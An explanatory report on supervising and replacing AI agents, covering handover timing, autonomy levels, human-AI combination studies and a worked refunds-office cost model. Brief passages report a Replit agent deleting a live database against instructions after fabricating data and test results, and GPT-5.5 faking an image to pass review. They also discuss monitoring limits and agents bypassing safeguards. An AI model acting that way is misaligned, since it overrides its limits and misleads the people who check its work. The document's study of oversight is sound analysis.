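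A supervisor who steps in also has to decide how long to stay involved. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, treat this as a problem of changing risk. They start from evidence that an agent's errors lead to more errors because the agent reuses its own wrong output. In July 2025, for example, a programming agent from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had already fabricated data and test results, which a supervisor could have taken as a warning.

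The model uses a Hawkes process, a standard way to describe events that make further events more likely. In a simplified version, the rate of incidents at time *t* is

*μ* + Σ *a* × 2^(−(*t* − *tᵢ*)/*h*)

*μ* is the normal rate, *tᵢ* is the time of each past incident, *a* is how much each incident adds to the rate, and *h* is how long that addition takes to halve. Suppose the refunds agent normally has 0.1 incidents an hour, each incident adds 0.5, and the addition halves every 30 minutes. One incident raises the rate to 0.6 an hour, and a second one ten minutes later raises it to about 1.0, ten times the normal rate.

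If an incident costs $400 and a supervisor prevents 60% of incidents, each hour of supervision saves $240 times the hourly incident rate. At $30 an hour, the supervisor is worth having when the rate is above 0.125 incidents per hour. The supervisor should therefore take over after the first incident and hand control back about two hours and ten minutes later if nothing else goes wrong. If a second incident happens despite the supervision, the supervisor should stay for a little over two and a half hours after it.

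The full model separates false beliefs from wrong actions, lets each make the other more likely, and assumes that checking weakens this effect. It also penalizes every handover, since a person needs time to understand what the agent has been doing. In simulations where the agent started in charge, people were in control 46% of the time in the standard case, 0.9% when errors were half as contagious, and 74% when they were one and a half times as contagious. More expensive supervisors took control less, and with higher handover penalties, whoever started in control stayed there longer. Switching control based on recent incidents scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout.

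Those results come from an invented environment. Yan and colleagues also found that past incidents helped predict new ones in two sets of real agent records, but one of the tests contained only 52 incidents. The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, something flagged a problem only 31% of the time. A period without reported incidents may therefore mean that the agent has recovered or that it is building on an error nobody has noticed, and the model would return control in both cases. Someone in the office should check the agent's recent work before handing back control, even if the waiting period is over.

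In the model, the supervisor chooses the rate of handovers, but each one happens at a random moment, so a handover can't serve as an emergency stop. An agent that starts paying the same claim repeatedly needs a limit that stops it immediately.

### Full autonomy and mandatory approval

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against removing people altogether. It ranks systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, chooses tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set.

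They argue that each level of autonomy adds ways to cause harm. An agent can act on a wrong answer and then build further actions on that mistake. Actions that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination, and an agent that writes its own code may bypass a safeguard its developers thought complete. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks, and prefer agents that leave people some control. They argue that very capable systems could still help solve problems such as hunger or climate change under human control, so seeking those benefits doesn't require full autonomy.

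In 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports keeping people involved, but those people had independent evidence. A person who saw only the faulty computer's report and a button marked "approve" might have provided little protection.

Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The experiment with planted commands supports the objection to requiring approval for every action, but it doesn't show that monitoring is effective. The usage study didn't measure how many errors people caught while monitoring.

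The two positions are closer than they look. Mitchell and colleagues oppose full autonomy, but they don't demand approval at every step. In a later paper on how overseeing agents wears people down, they recommend setting limits within which an agent can act freely, reviewing related actions together, and stopping the agent before consequential actions. Both sides would let the refunds agent search order records without approval.

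Mitchell and colleagues disagree more with Anthropic over whether watching an agent will remain a workable way to supervise it. Anthropic found that experienced users give the agent more freedom, and it regards this as a reasonable response to growing skill. Mitchell and colleagues worry that the same users are losing the skills they would need to intervene. They add that agents trained on the approvals of tired users may learn to write plans that are easy to accept. They consider the reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but respond that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while keeping track of a plan in progress.

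A deployer could test this disagreement on its own staff by planting errors in agents' plans and logs every few months and comparing catch rates. If experienced supervisors interrupt more often but catch fewer planted errors, the extra interruptions aren't providing the control that Anthropic hopes for.

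## Choosing between assisting workers and replacing them

Reviewers and supervisors check work that an AI has already done. A deployer can also leave the decision with a worker and use the AI to help, which economists call augmentation. Replacement means the AI does the work instead of that worker. The choice affects the cost of each decision and whether anyone can still do the work if the AI fails.

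### Four ways to run the refunds office

Suppose a refunds clerk working without AI spends 24 minutes on each request, at a labour cost of $12, and gets 4% of decisions wrong. If an AI looks up the order and suggests a decision, the clerk takes 20 minutes and gets 2% wrong. The AI costs $0.50 a request and is wrong 2.4% of the time, the rate the office measured in its 250 test cases. The reviewer has the usual catch rate and false override rate.

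| Arrangement | Labour and AI | Error rate | Cost of errors | Total per request | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | $12.00 | 4% | $16.00 | $28.00 | 25 |
| Clerk advised by AI | $10.50 | 2% | $8.00 | $18.50 | 21 |
| AI with a reviewer | $5.50 | 1.9% | $7.74 | $13.24 | 10 |
| AI alone | $0.50 | 2.4% | $9.60 | $10.10 | 0 |

The advised clerk and the reviewer leave almost the same number of errors, but the reviewer spends half as long on each request. Human review therefore also replaces workers. A person still approves every decision, but the office needs 10 people instead of 25. The table lists no staff for an AI acting alone, though auditing a tenth of its decisions would keep one reviewer busy and add $0.50 a request.

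If the AI is wrong 6% of the time, AI with a reviewer becomes cheaper than AI alone ($18.86 a request compared with $24.50), because 6% is above the break-even error rate of 3.7%. The advised clerk, at $18.50, would look slightly cheaper than either. But a worse AI would probably give worse advice, and the clerk's cost advantage would disappear if the clerk's error rate rose from 2% to 2.1%.

A cheaper arrangement can make more wrong decisions. Even with a 6% error rate, AI alone costs $3.50 less per request than a clerk alone, although it makes 600 wrong decisions a month instead of 400. It remains cheaper until its error rate reaches 6.9%.

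The least certain figure in the table is the advised clerk's 2% error rate. It rests on the assumption that a clerk with a 4% error rate and an AI with a 2.4% error rate do better together than either does alone, which experiments suggest is unusual.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary.

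People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% range 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. Two tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, from the same research team and with the same experimental design, illustrate this. In identifying birds in photographs, people were 81% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they were 90% accurate. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they were 69%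 accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, although they didn't test this.

Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between set options, but gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain itself could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks.

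These results are mainly evidence against having a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which was the arrangement in more than 95% of the set-ups. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The comparison is also demanding, because it sets the combination against whichever of the two did better alone, which the researchers knew afterwards. A deployer that has measured neither its staff nor its AI could easily pick the worse one.

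Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so a later analysis of generative AI is a useful check. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and analyse the studies. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern was the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers audited just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the agents' mistakes may remain.

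Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments that divided the work, for instance by giving each different subtasks. That is a reason to try this approach, but not proof that it helps, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. In the refunds office, the AI could settle claims that depend on dates and prices while clerks phone customers about missing parcels.

Deciding refunds is a choice between set options, and the AI is better at it than the clerks. In such cases, combinations of people and AI have tended to do worse than the AI alone, so the office should test the 2% error rate expected of advised clerks before relying on it. If the rate were 3%, the arrangement would cost $22.50 a request. The same doubt applies to the reviewer, who has to catch at least 41% of the AI's errors to leave fewer wrong decisions than the AI alone.

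Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: people and AI together should outperform the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than people alone. The higher standard makes sense for the refunds office, which is free to let the AI act alone. A British hospital can't legally let an AI report X-rays by itself, so it may reasonably ask only whether its radiologists do better with AI than without.

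### AI against doctors on hard diagnoses

An AI can be much more accurate than the people it might replace. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that question a patient, order tests and debate the possible causes. In a study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Generalist doctors who could consult reference material got 36% right. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

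IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that specialists or teams from several disciplines would normally handle the hardest cases, and the study didn't include them. The 83% and 36% therefore don't show what a hospital would gain by replacing the people who now handle those cases. The emergency result is more relevant to replacement because generalists do see such patients.

Both results come from simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier version of the test, built from 304 published cases. The doctor or AI asks for a fact or a test result, and a language model with the case file supplies it. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and get worse while they wait for results. Published diagnostic puzzles also can't show how often the system would send a healthy person for needless tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores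 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study didn't establish whether patients would fare better, but Microsoft plans a hospital study.

A doctor with access to such a system may do worse than the system alone. Sánchez describes a trial that gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from using the model, but the doctors who had it clearly didn't gain most of its advantage.

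Sánchez suggests that the form of the AI's output may explain this. An AI that marks suspicious spots during a colonoscopy shows the doctor where to look, and in one randomised trial it raised the share of examinations that found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. By contrast, checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is still a hypothesis, but it is another reason for the refunds office to attach the original evidence to every case.

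### Succeeding on 41% of freelance projects

Many jobs have no set list of answers. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. It contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

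In October 2025 the best agent met the professional's standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, about twice the 21.3% of Claude Opus 5.5 and the 20.8% of GPT-6 Astra. A client who used the best of these agents without checking its work would get results below the professional's standard on 59% of projects. A second freelancer wouldn't always match the first one either, so the agents shouldn't be compared with a score of 100%.

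If an expert checks the AI's work, even that success rate can save the client money. The average project paid $600. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* budgeted $150 per project for the earlier Fable 5. Suppose an AI attempt costs that much and an expert charges $50 to check the result. If the client tries the AI first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, the average cost is about $552, a saving of 8%. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the average would have been about $705, more than the cost of hiring the freelancer straight away. These figures assume that failed work is worthless. If a freelancer could repair it in half the time it takes to start from scratch, the client would save more, which is the argument for using the AI as an assistant.

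The checker has to be competent, which for now means a person. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.25%. At least 65% of the work it passed was therefore not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and an inspector could discover this only by opening the crude 3D model the picture was supposed to show.

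The agents' success rate didn't fall as projects took professionals longer. They failed to transcribe a short piece of music but finished some art and programming projects that would take a person hours. A client therefore can't use length alone to decide which projects to keep for people, and has to measure success separately for each type of work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. But scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, so a decision to keep people on a type of work needs review within the year.

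### Loss of skill

Assistance keeps workers in their jobs, but it may weaken their skills. Sánchez reviews the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of four endoscopy centres in Poland. The centres had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, but doctors still did some examinations without it. In these unassisted examinations, 19 experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

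The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% range runs from 1.6 to 10.5. But the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random. The patients later examined without AI may have differed from the earlier patients, and the season or some other change at the centres could have contributed to the fall. Three months is also too short to show that a loss lasts. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured loss of skill among doctors using AI, and treats this one as an early signal.

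Even if AI did cause the whole decline, it could still be worth using. The randomised trial found a gain of 14.4 percentage points with AI. If a hospital saw that gain in assisted examinations and a loss of 6 points in the others, it would have a net gain if it used AI in at least 30% of all examinations. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different hospitals. A loss of skill would matter most where the AI often breaks down, or when doctors move to a hospital without it.

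The Polish doctors were still doing every examination themselves, so the study is about assistance rather than replacement. A refunds office that keeps its clerks and gives them AI advice can't assume they could go back to working alone at a 4% error rate. Bainbridge's remedy of regular practice without the machine would cost $9,500 a month if the clerks decided a tenth of requests without AI advice. If the office chose those requests at random, it would also learn the clerks' unaided error rate, which it needs to compare the four arrangements.

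Workers who are replaced get no practice at the work. If the office dismissed its clerks and the AI then failed, the office would need to recruit and train about 25 people while requests piled up.

### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the AI assistant, and later that year estimated that it was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

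Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course faster. In July 2025 it announced plans to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised to the staff and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate.

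We can't estimate how often replacement fails from two reversals, because a company that rehires people after boasting about its AI is more likely to make the news than one that quietly manages with fewer staff. Klarna may also have successfully replaced most routine work and misjudged only the rest. The cases do suggest that both companies relied on the wrong measurements. Klarna's early announcement stressed the volume and speed of conversations and customers' satisfaction, none of which is an error rate. The bank assumed that calls had fallen, although its own staff could see the queues.

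Waiting for better measurements costs money. If the refunds office moved from clerks alone to AI with a reviewer, keeping the 15 surplus clerks for three months would cost about $210,000. The office could reduce this cost by leaving vacancies unfilled and giving the clerks other work. An office with no other work for them might reasonably choose a shorter trial, especially if it could hire experienced clerks again within weeks.

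### The case for replacement

Replacement makes most sense when the AI is more accurate than the worker and adding a person doesn't improve the result. At an error rate of 2.4%, the refunds AI makes 240 wrong decisions a month, while unaided clerks make 400. Leaving those decisions to clerks to protect their jobs would mean 160 more wrong decisions each month, and there may be better ways to help the clerks.

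An AI can also serve people in places where there is no worker for it to assist. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. It detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. A good specialist might do better, but a clinic with no specialist should compare the AI with not screening at all.

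Uncertainty about the error rate weakens this case less than one might expect. Suppose the refunds office thinks the AI's true rate is either 2.4% or 6%. Compared with advised clerks who are wrong 2% of the time, AI alone saves $8.40 a request at the lower rate and costs $6.00 more at the higher one. The office should replace the clerks unless it thinks the probability of the higher rate is above about 58%. If the alternative is AI and a reviewer, the threshold is about 36%.

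### The case for assistance

The four totals leave out the risk of a faulty update, which could cost $4 million in a month. AI alone saves the office $84,000 a month compared with advised clerks. If the clerks would have noticed the fault immediately, one such month every four years would cancel the saving. Supporters of replacement can answer that a daily audit could catch the fault without 21 clerks. If the audit stopped the AI within a day, the loss would be limited to about $200,000, and the fault would have to recur every two or three months to cancel the saving.

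Assisting workers is therefore hard to justify on cost for routine refunds. It is easier to justify where workers are more accurate than the AI, as with the bird photographs, where the work involves creating something and a person can improve on a draft, or where the AI fails often but a professional can fix the result quickly. Assistance also keeps people in the organisation who know the job, which matters more when nobody can say how the AI will perform after its next update.

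Assistance can also be a sensible way to start. If clerks record their decisions before seeing the AI's, the office will know after a few months whether the clerks do better than the AI, and on which kinds of request.

### Who bears the errors and who keeps the savings

Each of the four totals includes everyone's costs, but the office making the choice bears only some of them. Suppose again that customers bear half the cost of errors. The table shows the monthly effect of replacing unaided clerks with AI alone, at the measured error rate and at a much higher one.

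| AI error rate | Change for the office | Change for customers | Wages the office stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | Gains $147,000 | Gain $32,000 | $120,000 |
| 8% | Gains $35,000 | Lose $80,000 | $120,000 |

At a 2.4% error rate, both the office and its customers benefit. At 8%, the customers lose more than twice what the office gains, but replacing the clerks stays profitable for the office until the error rate reaches nearly 10%. An office that had to compensate customers in full would stop replacing clerks at 6.9%, the point at which the AI costs more overall than they do. Compensation works only if the office finds the customers it has wronged, including those who never complain.

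The clerks lose under both error rates. Most of them will eventually do other work, so society doesn't lose the full value of their wages, but they have to search for that work and may earn less afterwards. With reliable AI, the office could easily afford to share the gain with them. Three months' pay for all 25 clerks would cost $360,000, or about two and a half months of the office's savings at the 2.4% error rate. At 8%, it would take more than ten months of savings, and the money would come from customers' losses.
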